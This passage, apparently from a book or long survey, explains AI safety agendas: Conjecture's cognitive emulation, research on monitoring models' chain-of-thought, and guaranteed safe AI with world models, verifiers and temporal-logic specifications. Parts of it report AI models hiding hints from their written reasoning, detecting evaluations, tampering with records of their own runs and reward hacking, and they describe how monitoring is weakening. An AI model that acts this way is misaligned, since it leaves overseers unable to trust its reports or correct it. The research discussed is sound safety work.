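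They did not consider the method safe as it stands. Minecraft limits what Voyager can do, much as the rules of Go limit AlphaGo. A similar system that controlled a real computer's keyboard and mouse would have no limit on what it might learn. They argued that such a system would be easy to make manageable, because each new skill is an ordinary program that people or software can check before it enters the library.

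Voyager's skill library shows how much work it takes to keep such code manageable. Some of the skills that Leahy and Alfour found there have sensible names, such as `craftChest.js` and `mineCoalOre.js`. Others include `catchFiveFishSafely.js`, `mineCopperOreWithStonePickaxe.js` and `mineFiveCoalOresV2.js`. A competent programmer would write one mining skill and let the user specify the material, amount and tool. Judging by these names, Voyager fixed those details inside separate skills. The "V2" suggests a second version, and anyone who changes one version has to find out which other skills rely on it. Each file may be readable while the library as a whole gets harder to follow, as can happen with code written entirely by engineers, such as the Oracle database.

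Leahy and Alfour see keeping such a library tidy as the key problem of this phase. They suggest borrowing from good software practice, with stricter type systems (rules that let a computer reject some mistakes before a program runs), methods for proving programs correct, and complexity measures such as cyclomatic complexity. For a simple program, cyclomatic complexity is the number of yes-or-no decisions in the code plus one. The repair program has two decisions, one about the address and one about urgency, so its score is 3.

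This measure would need to change before it could help here. A program consisting of the single call "deal with this email" contains no decisions and scores 1, the best possible score, although all its decisions take place inside the model, where nobody can read them. Using the score to reward simple code would push programmers to move work out of the readable code and into the model. Leahy and Alfour say they want to improve on the old measures, but they do not mention this problem.

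### Teaching a model one fact at a time

Some abilities are poorly suited to code. A writing style is hard to express as rules, some tasks must finish faster than a long chain of calls allows, and some facts must be available to the model whatever its task. In these cases developers have to change the model itself, usually by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples) and then checking whether its test scores improve.

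Leahy and Alfour wanted a procedure they called deliberate teaching, in which the developer adds one piece of knowledge, checks whether the model has learned it, finds out what else changed, and reverses the step if the results are unsatisfactory. Suppose the housing association teaches its model that water near a light fitting is dangerous. The association would then ask whether water near a fuse box is dangerous, where the answer should also be yes, and whether water near a window is, where a model that had learned "all leaks are emergencies" would wrongly answer yes. Fine-tuning already allows a crude version of this, but developers lack a way to predict the side effects and a reason to believe that they have thought of all the questions worth asking.

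Another problem with existing models is that they contain knowledge nobody selected. Conjecture's long-term answer was the "empty language model". Developers would first train it only on patterns, with no facts, and then add the facts they wanted one by one. They would know both what information went in and what the model had generalised from it, which Leahy and Alfour call cognitive provenance, so its abilities should not surprise them as GPT-3's had. Leahy and Alfour hoped this would eventually allow tests of single abilities and even formal guarantees.

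It is unclear whether anyone can separate patterns from facts this cleanly. Grammar is presumably a pattern and the housing office's address is a fact, but the knowledge that water conducts electricity could be either, and so could the knowledge that people who apologise for complaining often understate the problem. A model that has learned enough patterns to summarise emails well has probably also learned a good deal about the people who write them. Leahy and Alfour recognise a small version of this difficulty, since one side effect they wanted to prevent was a model learning human psychology from programmers' code comments.

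Conjecture never got far enough to find out. According to the roadmap, a true empty language model was too expensive, and interested funders should get in touch. A reader objected that a doctoral student with two graphics chips could perhaps make a start, and that what was missing seemed to be theory. Leahy answered that he could not afford a new team or the computers to train models from scratch, and that he wanted experimental results before more theory. Conjecture worked on fine-tuning instead, trying to teach a model a set of facts or instructions and predict how it would generalise from them. Leahy and Alfour reported "significant progress" but gave no measurements.

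### Supervising the steps

Ought, a nonprofit research group, argued in 2022 for a similar approach, which it summed up as supervising the process and not the outcome. Developers can reward a system for good final results, however it reaches them, or they can divide a task into steps that people understand and judge each step. For a forecast about the next thirty years or a plan for AI safety, the results come too late to use in training. Rewarding results can also train a system to take steps that score well but that nobody would approve of. If the association trained the repair program on tenants' satisfaction ratings, the summary step might learn to describe faults in whatever way leads to pleasant replies. An assessor judging the summaries themselves would mark the missing light as an error.

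Ought's and Conjecture's approaches both assume that the steps people read are the ones that produce the answer. In a program like the repair system, the way the parts connect partly guarantees this. The call that judges urgency receives the summary and nothing else about the tenant, so its answer must be based on the summary, apart from what the model learned in training. This guarantee doesn't depend on the model describing its reasoning accurately, but it doesn't cover what happens inside each call.

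The obvious way to look further inside is to have the model write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Current models often produce pages of it, but a model can write one line of reasoning and reach its answer by another. Claude gave its explanation about carrying the 1 after it had answered, but reasoning written before an answer can mislead too. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to the answers to exam questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's written reasoning usually didn't mention the hint.

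OpenAI researchers argue in *Monitoring Monitorability* that, for most practical purposes, overseers need monitorability rather than faithful reasoning in this strict sense. They define monitorability as how well someone can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. Reading models' written reasoning has already helped people expose reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task properly.

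This seems right for catching misconduct. But Conjecture promised its users a causal trace that shows why a system made each decision. A monitor that reliably spots sabotage would report nothing about the kitchen light, because the summary step involved no sabotage. A user who wants to correct ordinary mistakes needs to know the real reasons for the system's decisions, including mundane ones.

### How much one call can hide

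Even the weaker standard is getting harder to meet. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended that developers invest in reading models' reasoning as one safety method among several, but warned that the ability to do this may be fragile and asked developers to consider how their design choices affect it. Bengio was one of the paper's many co-authors.

In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, addressed the same worry in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on interviews with 25 experts. Its follow-up, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, came out on December 2, 2026 and is based on AISI's own tests of new models before release. In the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties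 that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

The most important result for Conjecture's design comes from AISI's tests of how well models solve mathematics problems without writing any working. AISI rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), earlier models had solved problems that would take such a student at most about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40. These times are estimates, and competition mathematics is only one kind of thinking, but the increase is large.

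In 2024, a programmer who divided a job into model calls could assume that each call was too small to hide much. If the same program runs on a newer model, a single call may do the equivalent of forty minutes of a talented student's work, none of it visible in the trace. Smaller steps would help, but they require more code to write and read. Conjecture's 2023 rule, to give each step the most specific model that can do it, also looks better now than it did then, though following it means giving up the newest general models, which customers tend to want.

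AISI also explicitly asked models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 notes that AISI gave no figure for how often anything similar happens in normal use. In another pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. That undermines every kind of behavioural testing, including the thousand trial summaries that the housing association might run. The problem is probably smaller for a narrow step than for an agent with a long task, since one sentence about a leak gives the model few clues that it is being tested.

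OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracked two proxies for monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing and how well it can control what it writes in its reasoning. Unwritten reasoning improved with better text prediction and with some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on other models' text could increase control over written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. Developers train larger models mainly to get better text prediction, so they are unlikely to give it up for readable reasoning.

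Written reasoning is still useful. OpenAI reported that some of its agents had tried to tamper with the records of their own runs, and their reasoning remained transparent in those cases. AISI considers monitoring most useful when bad behaviour is hard to conceal or needs long reasoning to carry out. It sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

### The end of Conjecture

In March 2026, fifteen months after the roadmap, Leahy announced in a retrospective that Conjecture was closing. He stepped down as chief executive and became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit he had previously advised that campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. The roadmap had invited developers to try Tactics and join an early test, but it named no customers and did not compare any CTAC program with an ordinary agent on the same task. The most developed part of cognitive emulation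 therefore has working tools but no published evidence about whether it makes AI more reliable.

Readers of the roadmap asked Leahy how this work would help with alignment. One suspected that Conjecture could make steady progress on easy, readable systems without addressing the hard problems that arise when a system is powerful enough to modify itself. Leahy replied that he hoped to make those problems irrelevant, because builders who can tell when they are about to create something they can't predict can choose to build something else. He described the agenda as a way of staying below AGI and as a grubby engineering compromise that he would not have chosen with an unlimited budget and 200 years.

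The same reader pointed out that companies have often chosen capability over readability when the two conflicted, and that they have a strong incentive to do so again. Leahy agreed that engineering could not settle this and called it a matter for governments. He also rejected pivotal acts, the older answer from MIRI's circle, as immoral and unrealistic. In his view, technical alignment research is irrelevant if nothing stops reckless developers from building a system that kills everyone.

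## Guaranteed safe AI and its model of the world

Conjecture wanted people to be able to follow how an AI reasons. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI are willing to use an AI whose reasoning people can't follow, and to check what it proposes to do instead. To do this they need a world model, which is an explicit mathematical description of what a proposal would bring about. Most of the dispute about their approach is over whether anyone can build a good enough world model.

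Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named the approach and set out its three components in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The 17 authors include Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. At the UK's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, those three and David Dalrymple had realised how similar their plans were. They don't claim to have invented the design. The General Problem Solver, an AI program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1961, arguably had the same three components.

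### What the guarantee covers

Suppose the operator of a dam wants an AI to decide how far to open the gates. Opening them wastes water that could generate electricity, but keeping them shut risks a flood in the town below. A guaranteed safe design would surround the AI with three other parts:

- The world model describes how rain, the gates and the level of the river affect one another.
- The safety specification sets the limit, for example that the chance of the river topping the town's flood wall in the next 24 hours must stay below 1%.
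- The verifier takes the gate settings that the AI proposes, works out the chance of a flood according to the world model, and lets the settings through only if they meet the specification.

The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier checks the settings, not the network. Designers can also verify the AI's whole way of choosing actions once, before switching it on. The verifier's result may be a proof or something weaker, such as an estimate that becomes more reliable with more computing power.

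In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition, the specification is a function that takes a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if it falls in a permitted range. The definition doesn't refer to the real river, so the operator learns only that the chance of a flood is below 1% if the world model is right. If the model leaves out a tributary, the proof is still valid, but the town may flood. Dalrymple and colleagues do require the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where that is feasible, but the verifier can't confirm that the model meets these requirements.

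They accept this condition because they think testing alone can't give enough confidence. OpenAI had people test ChatGPT for months before release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. The paper compares this with the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of bridges later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

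Dalrymple and colleagues also give a reason for inspecting a model of the world instead of the AI. The rules of chess fit on a page, while a program that plays chess well is far more complicated. If other domains are like chess, people will find it easier to write down how the world works than to understand a system that acts skilfully in it. They call this an empirical question whose answer may differ between domains.

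### The open agency architecture

Dalrymple, writing online as davidad, had sketched the plan in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He proposed to separate learning how the world works, planning, and acting, which an end-to-end system does all at once. AI systems would draft a model of the world and people would review it. Other AI systems would then search for plans inside the model, and a verifier would check those plans before anyone carried them out. The goal was to end the acute risk period, the same goal that MIRI had given to its minimal aligned AGI.

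The name and many of the high-level ideas came from the researcher Eric Drexler. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler points out that large jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug call for many skills over a long time. He sees no real gain in merging planning, deciding, doing and auditing into one opaque process.

Dalrymple argued that the separation need not make a system weaker, citing MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game and plans with it. He thought it could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go. But nobody trained MuZero's model to be readable, and Dalrymple wanted people to understand his world model as well as they understand existing science. He assumed this was feasible for a model accurate enough to end the acute risk period, and called that assumption the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis. If it was wrong, he expected the builders to find out before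 deployment, so the plan would fail without causing a catastrophe.

In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (April 2023), which Dalrymple proofread, Kolly and Segerie explained the plan for readers without the mathematical background. They compared the world model to a combination of Google Earth and two video games, one set in a city and one about space flight. The model would cover everything from quantum chemistry upwards, and people would check it line by line. Dalrymple agreed that this would be one of humanity's largest scientific projects, though he expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. Kolly and Segerie worried most about the delay, since the major AI companies would have to stop building larger models for at least a year. A later reviewer of the post was concerned that nobody had made a prototype, and wished for even a modest one, such as the same method applied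 to Super Mario.

The 2024 framework is less demanding, since a world model needs only as much detail as its specification and use require. The dam's operator, for example, can ignore quantum chemistry.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would give if it worked.

| Level | What describes the world | What is learned | Who can inspect it |
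|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing explicit; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the AI's design | Everything | Nobody |
| 1 | A trained simulator that is a black box | The whole simulator | Nobody can read it, but testers can compare its predictions with events |
| 2 | A trained generator of probabilistic causal models | The generator and the models it produces | Testers can check whether it gives enough weight to models that people wrote |
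| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models | Possibly the drafts | Human experts, who audit all of it |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics | Possibly the drafts | Anyone able to check the proof |
| 5 | Nothing; the specification must hold in every possible world | Nothing about the world | Anyone able to read the specification |

At level 1, the dam's operator might train a network on decades of rainfall and river readings. It could predict ordinary days very well, but the operator would have no way of knowing what it had learned about a storm larger than any on record. *PoE-World* (2025), by Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, gives an example from video games. Diamond, a neural simulator trained on almost 100 hours of play, still sometimes simulated the player walking through a wall. A planner that searches hard for good results inside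 such a simulator is likely to find plans that rely on these errors.

The probabilistic causal models of level 2 are easier to question. Such a model lists the quantities that matter, which of them affect which, and the odds of each outcome, so an engineer can use it to work out what would happen if somebody closed a gate. At this level a network learns to generate many of these models and to favour the ones that explain the data best, an idea that Bengio has developed furthest. People can read any model they sample from the generator, but nobody has read them all, so the test is indirect. If hydrologists already have a good model of the river, the generator should give it a substantial probability.

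Level 3 replaces that test with a full audit. AI may still write the drafts, but experts review everything the verifier will use. Someone who knows the valley can then notice a missing tributary.

At level 4 a proof connects the model to physics. An abstraction drops detail, for example by treating the reservoir as one volume of water instead of tracking every molecule. It is sound if it allows everything the detailed system could do. To test this, a mathematician can compare running the detailed system forward and then summarising the result with summarising the starting state and then running the simple model. The simple model has to allow every result of the detailed one. Proofs like this would take immense computation for anything large, and physics alone would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from the laws of physics,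 just as the risk of a flood depends on how full the reservoir is today.

Level 5 is an odd top to the scale because its guarantees are the firmest but the least informative about harm. Without a model of the world, a specification can only relate the AI's outputs to its inputs. For example, a program can obey the rule "never send a command to open the gates by more than ten centimetres a minute" in any world, whatever the weather, but the rule doesn't cover what the water does to the town.

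*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* puts models that engineers write by hand at level 4 or 5, which seems too high. Its examples of hand-written models include epidemic simulators, which nobody has derived from physics and which are not true in all possible worlds. By the paper's own definitions, these belong at level 3. The paper allows one system to mix levels, with strict models for its sensors and looser ones for the public, but a guarantee that relies on both is only as trustworthy as the looser one.

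### Carrying a range of probabilities

A model of the dam has to allow for two kinds of uncertainty. The operator may know from long records that heavy rain falls on one day in ten. This is ordinary, or Bayesian, uncertainty, which a single probability can express. But after the climate has changed, nobody may know the new probability. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. If the model's builders choose a single number anyway, the model won't show that they were guessing.

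Dalrymple's remedy is to give the model a set of probability distributions instead of one, and to require the verifier to show that the limit holds for every member of the set. In the framework's notation, a world model is a function

$$m : S \times A \rightarrow \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S))$$

For each state of the world *S* and action *A*, it returns a set ($\mathcal{P}$) of probability distributions ($\Delta$) over what the AI will observe (*O*) and the state that comes next. Mathematicians call such sets credal sets and the general subject imprecise probability. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Dalrymple drew on, is a version of it. He compared credal sets to interval arithmetic (computing with upper and lower bounds), which Soares had used to explain what MIRI was looking for.

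An invented calculation shows what the set does. Say the AI proposes to keep the gates nearly shut, which carries a 4% chance of a flood if a storm comes and 0.1% if it doesn't. With a 10% chance of a storm, the overall risk is

0.10 × 4% + 0.90 × 0.1% = 0.49%

and the plan passes the 1% limit. Now suppose the model gives the chance of a storm only as somewhere between 5% and 40%. The verifier has to use the worst case:

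0.40 × 4% + 0.60 × 0.1% = 1.66%

The plan fails, and the operator has to release water that would probably have generated electricity. If nothing were known about storms, the figure would be 4%, and a careful verifier might reject every useful plan. One defender of the approach has said that it is most likely to fail by producing an AI that does nothing.

The range has to be wide enough to include the true value and narrow enough that some useful plans can pass. If the modellers had set the upper end at 20%, the plan would have passed with a worst-case risk of 0.88%. But if the real chance of a storm had been 60%, the real risk would have been about 2.4%, and the proof would have been useless even though it was correct. Kolly and Segerie point out that a set of models helps with the unknowns people can name but leaves out whatever nobody thought of.

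A purely worst-case model, with no probabilities, would be useless for a different reason. A commenter under Dalrymple's post said that plans should not have to survive the worst that the random motion of molecules could do. The model uses ordinary probabilities for such random events and assumes the worst case for whatever a hostile AI might exploit. The commenter thought that most of the work in the plan was hidden in finding this balance, and that if it could be found, there should be a toy example that shows it.

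Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people in the same way. They reason that a model that accurately predicted human behaviour would itself be an AGI, and probably not a readable one. Their model instead specifies a set of things that each person might do, and the verifier has to confirm that the system is safe whichever they choose. For the dam, this could mean assuming that someone may be standing on the riverbank at any time, which rules out opening the gates suddenly without a siren. This restriction is tolerable because a person on a riverbank can do only a limited range of things.

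### The objection that the difficulty has only moved

Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed safe AI, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds both like formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification. But they doubt it can guarantee that an AI system is safe.

Dickson argues that people can prove things about systems of symbols but not about the world. For example, engineers of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, used a verification tool to show that its landing software was free of certain internal faults. But they had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a broken transistor would not stop the software. By one analysis, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of a Mars mission. Similarly, makers of self-driving cars have spent heavily on formal methods, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

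Dickson's most elaborate example is machines that make DNA to order. He argues that predicting exactly what a new virus would do to someone would require simulating the virus and the whole body over years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has some 36 trillion cells. The model would also need a finely detailed starting state, and Google's scientists needed 1.4 petabytes to map about a millionth of one brain.

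Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool used by about a million developers to test programs on large numbers of generated inputs. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he tells the designers of the world-model approach that "you've just moved it around a bit", because instead of convincing people that an AI is safe, they now have to convince people that a model matches reality. He would prefer them to spend the time listing the dangers they are worried about and working out directly whether each could happen. He said that proving DNA sequences safe would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He also thinks that limiting AI to the role of a tool is unstable, because anyone can set up a loop that asks the tool for the best action and carries it out. Leahy has the same worry about cognitive emulation.

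Dalrymple and colleagues expected this kind of objection, and one of their answers is weak. They argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough for accurate models to exist. But a capable AI could adjust as it goes and plan with a model that nobody can read, while the verifier needs a model that people can audit and that covers every plan it approves. A better answer is that any safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and guaranteed safe AI requires people to write them down where others can dispute them. This is an advantage over a safety test with unstated assumptions, although the written assumptions may still be false.

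### The replies

Nora Ammann, one of the 17 authors, answered the critics in early 2025 with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She concedes that a guarantee applies only to a model of the world, but argues that safety depends on the model being sound, which doesn't require it to be precise. For example, a model that gives the temperature only as "below 50 degrees" may be correct. Similarly, a model that predicts ranges needs only rough measurements of the starting conditions.

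She also describes a safeguard for when the model is wrong. A runtime monitor checks whether events stay within what the model allows, and if they don't, it hands control to a simpler, more cautious backup system. At the dam, if an upstream gauge showed more water than the model allows, a fixed rule would control the gates.

In a comment under Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea that would be "entirely pointless" if there were a guarantee. This is unfair as a criticism of the design, because the guarantee depends on a condition and the monitor checks whether that condition still holds. It is fairer as a criticism of the name, and a supporter in the same discussion admitted that "guaranteed" suggests something stronger than one layer of defence among several. Monitoring also depends on having time to react. Water rises over hours, but nobody can recall a virus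 once it has been released.

The two sides of the DNA debate were partly arguing about different machines. Dalrymple and colleagues mention machines that provably can't make certain listed pathogens, which requires no model of the body. But they also describe an AI that would judge the risk of any sequence, with "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology" as its world model, and Dickson's objection applies to that version. Steve Omohundro, a co-author, replied to Hatfield-Dodds that he and Tegmark had never meant a machine that works out what is safe. In their proposal, a board of experts would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would make nothing else. The proof would then cover the locks and software, and the board would judge the biology.

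Ammann also tried to show that some of the biology could be modeled. She suggested that to show a virus can't infect people, scientists need only model whether any of its proteins could help it through the outer membrane of a human cell. This model is cautious, and would block some helpful gene therapies. But it covers only one route to harm, and Dickson had pointed out others, such as inserting a sequence directly into a person's cells.

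Omohundro wrote that formal methods don't make safety easy, but that a complex system without a proof of safety very probably has a vulnerability, which a powerful AI will find. He also distinguished analysing the world from designing something in it. Instead of simulating every atom, for example, chip makers follow design rules that keep their circuits within the range where simple models are reliable.

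### Where the world model can be good enough

Omohundro's distinction is the best guide to which uses of guaranteed safe AI remain viable. Ammann herself recommends the approach for domains that scientists understand well and where chaotic behaviour doesn't dominate.

Software is the strongest case, because a program's world is mostly the processor's instructions, which people designed. Engineers have already verified a small operating-system core, seL4, and Ammann mainly hopes that AI will make such work cheap enough to replace vulnerable code on a large scale. But even a model of software leaves things out, and attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting physical quirks of the hardware that the proofs didn't cover. Engineers can reduce this gap with verified chips and tamper-resistant casings, because people design the hardware too.

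Power grids and dams are good cases too. Their physics is familiar, and the combined demand of a million households is fairly regular, even though nobody can predict when one of them will switch on a kettle. The operator can monitor the whole system and keep a backup ready. The weak points are rare weather and people who deliberately act together, such as traders or saboteurs, whose choices don't average out. Factory robots and supply chains are similar. One defender of the approach suggested robots that install solar panels without harming animals and speak to people only from a fixed script.

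Cars and household robots are harder because strangers nearby can act unexpectedly. A cautious model might still support narrow guarantees, such as never exceeding a certain speed near a person. Dalrymple and colleagues also give the examples of medical diagnosis, with "a model of the human body", and stabilising the climate. Neither has a level 3 model, or anything close to one, that would support the guarantee they describe.

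Guaranteed safe AI rules out open-ended conversation, and Ammann agrees. She calls language too open a domain for a formal specification of safety. The cautious treatment of people that works for the riverbank also fails here. A bystander can only walk so fast, but nobody can put a similar limit on what someone might do after talking for an hour to an AI that understands them better than they understand themselves. Someone asked Ammann how to make a sound model of human psychology. In another reader's summary of what the design implies, the AI would answer only questions with a single provably correct answer, so that it could only give that answer or decline, and people would limit how many times they asked. The same reader noted that an AI could still send extra signals through how long it took to reply.

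This leaves a gap between the argument for the approach and its uses, which was Hatfield-Dodds's main complaint. He said that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to show that the approach is feasible, but the dangers of advanced AI in general to show why it matters. Ammann answers that the benefits of many narrow systems accumulate, since securing software, power and water would leave a hostile AI or a criminal with far fewer ways to do damage. She also limits the claim to AI that is too dangerous to talk to directly but can't yet discover and exploit new physical principles by thought alone, because such discoveries would lie outside the model. Within those limits the approach seems worth having, but it doesn't cover the chatbots and general assistants that most people use.

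### World models that language models write

Dalrymple and colleagues think engineers can write some world models by hand but may need AI to model very complex systems, such as the world economy. Dickson doubted that AI would help with modelling until it was already too dangerous. Ammann replied that AI was starting to help, and cited WorldCoder, a system in which a language model writes a Python program that predicts how its environment will behave. She didn't want to automate the work fully, because the AI's mistakes or deceptions would then end up in the model. She preferred AI assistants whose drafts experts can audit.

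Piriyakulkij and colleagues soon went further than WorldCoder. They showed their system less than a minute of play from an Atari game, and a language model wrote hundreds of tiny programs, each stating one rule. One rule might be that the player dies on touching a skull. Another might set the player's speed when someone presses "left" on a platform. The system turns each rule into a probability distribution over what happens next and multiplies them together:

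$$p(\text{next}) \propto \prod_i p_i(\text{next})^{\theta_i}$$

The weight $\theta_i$ measures how much to trust rule *i*. The system fits the weights to the recorded play and deletes rules whose weight is too low. The remaining rules can total more than 4,000 lines of code that a person could read.

A planner using this model collected the first key in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a notoriously hard game, and in a rearranged version that it had never seen. WorldCoder failed to collect the key in either version, as did PPO, a standard learning method without an explicit model, after 20 million steps of practice. The planner did less well at Pong, where it lost by about 12 points on average. WorldCoder lost by 17, while PPO eventually won by 17. The system also needed other software to turn the screen into a list of objects, which the researchers had to repair by hand for each game. Its predictions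 tended to include futures that could not happen, which is safer than leaving out possible ones, but nobody proved that they included every possible future. In the framework's terms, this is material for a level 3 model that no expert has audited.

Later systems follow a similar pattern. *One Life to Learn* (2025) presents a method for learning readable rules for partly random environments from unguided exploration. In *Mind-Studio* (2026), a language model writes several candidate simulators of a game, and the researchers keep the one that best predicts recorded moves that weren't used to write it.

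Games provide recordings to check a model against, but new situations in the world usually don't. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) tested language models that had only a written description to work from. They asked five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to formalise nine simple games for which the researchers had written reference versions. Of the 135 results, 134 passed mechanical checks, such as whether the code ran and the probabilities added up to one, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The average score was 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match. All 27 of Claude's results passed these checks, but only one was an exact match. In one game, Claude invented bid sizes that the description had ruled out, and its version had 101 states where the reference was compact.

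Some of the mismatch comes from the scoring method. A good world model can divide a situation up differently from the reference, and three hand-written world models that the researchers used to test their scoring got between 0.68 and 0.78. The researchers had also switched off the language models' reasoning modes. But the same description still led to quite different worlds. When each language model was given the same prompt three times for each game, only 4 of the 45 pairings of language model and game matched the reference every time.

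In the games, the models' errors were mostly additions. In nine loosely described scenarios about scarce resources and conflicting interests, four of the five models mostly left things out, and included between 21% and 38% of the structure that the researchers expected. Omissions are usually worse for a safety guarantee, because a disaster missing from the model can lead the verifier to approve a plan it should have refused, while an invented one makes it too strict. An auditor checking the model of a dam will also notice an invented gate more easily than a missing tributary.

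Checklists didn't help much with this. Naming the country in a scenario barely changed the scores on an automatic test of meaning, but it changed the structure of the models that most systems wrote. In one case, Llama wrote a model with 16 states for a Native American setting in the United States and one with 8 states for India. The researchers had only one sample of each, so chance may explain part of the difference. They have not yet asked people to judge which changes were justified, and they did not measure how much such errors would alter a planner's decisions.

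## Safety specifications and proof certificates

Even with a good world model, somebody has to write down which outcomes are acceptable, and the verifier has to show that a plan leads only to those outcomes. Both jobs are easier to follow with a simpler example than the dam. Suppose an AI controls the pump that fills a hospital's rooftop water tank, while the taps inside drain it. The level is a whole number from 0 to 10, and at 10 the tank overflows.

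### Writing "safe" as a formula

Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) credits the computer scientist Amir Pnueli with bringing it to software by extending the older logic of necessity and possibility. A formula of linear temporal logic, a common version, is true or false of an entire infinite run of a system. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) builds these formulas from simple statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the level is 10", joined by "not", "and", "next" and "until". "Eventually" and "always" can be defined from these. "Eventually p" means that p happens at some point, whatever happens before it, and "always p" means that "not p" never happens.

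Three rules for the tank could be:

- always (the level is below 10)
- always (if the level is 1, then next the pump is on)
- always eventually (the level is at least 5)

A single overflow shows that a run broke the rule that the tank must never overflow, but no recording, however long, can show that a run broke the rule that the tank must eventually fill, because it might still fill later. A runtime monitor can therefore enforce the first rule but not the second, unless the designers add a deadline.

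The hospital's demand for water is partly random, so a realistic design can't make an overflow impossible. Probabilistic versions of temporal logic put a ceiling on the chance instead:

$$P_{\le 0.001}\,[\text{eventually (level} = 10)]$$

This formula requires the chance that the tank ever overflows to be at most one in a thousand.

AI developers more often describe what they want with a reward function, which gives a higher score to better results. Dalrymple and colleagues instead ask for a specification that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to push further. For example, an AI that earns a point for every litre it saves can always look for another litre, whereas an AI that has to keep the chance of an overflow below one in a thousand is finished once it has done so.

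A flat ceiling can be unfair to a helpful plan. Suppose a storm is on its way to the dam, and the town has a 3% chance of a flood if nobody touches the gates. The AI has a plan that cuts the risk to 2%. A limit of 1% would reject that plan and every other. For this reason Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of the ARIA programme that she now directs, suggests limiting the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. One way to write this is

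$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{plan}) - P(\text{harm} \mid \text{do nothing}) \le \delta$$

where δ is the extra risk that people are willing to accept. The world model has to supply both probabilities, including the one for a course of events that will never take place if the AI goes ahead.

Someone then has to define "doing nothing". For a controller that has run the tank for a year, it could mean leaving the pump as it is, switching it off or handing it back to the caretaker, and each gives a different figure for the added risk. An AI that does nothing while the town floods also counts as adding no risk. If a thousand plans each add an independent 0.1% chance of a disaster, the chance of at least one is about 63%, so the ceiling has to cover everything the AI does together. Proof can't settle how large δ should be, and Ammann wants the people who bear the risk to have a say in it.

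### Tanks and people

"The tank never overflows" is easy to formalise because it concerns one number that a sensor can read, and nobody disputes when that number has reached the limit. "No harm to people" is much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on the user's allergies, savings or family, so a formula for it would need a very detailed world model. The designers could forbid only advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. In borderline cases, people who agree on all the facts still disagree about whether anyone was harmed.

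The appendix to the 2024 paper gives an exact definition of harm. The definition starts from a causal model and adds a number between 0 and 1 for how good each outcome is, and a default value for what is normal in the circumstances. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than the default and some alternative would have led to a better one.

Suppose the dam's operator opens the gates to save the town, and the water ruins a farmer's crop. The farmer's utility is 0.8 if the field stays dry and 0.3 if it floods, and the default is 0.8. Opening the gates led to 0.3, which is below the default, and keeping them shut would have led to 0.8, so the operator harmed the farmer. But if the field floods most years, the town's lawyer could argue that the default is 0.3, in which case nobody harmed the farmer. The formula is precise, but its result depends on a default that the two sides will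 dispute. It also doesn't determine whether saving the town justified the damage. Dalrymple and colleagues offer the definition as a starting point and call applying it in a complex world model "to put it mildly, a challenge".

Designers can use a measurable proxy for harm, such as the number of people who go to hospital. But a capable AI may lower the number without reducing the harm, for instance by closing the road to the hospital. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and it means that a proxy adequate for writing a report may fail as the target of a powerful search. Learning the specification from examples of human choices doesn't avoid the difficulty, because most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, fit several different sets of preferences equally well.

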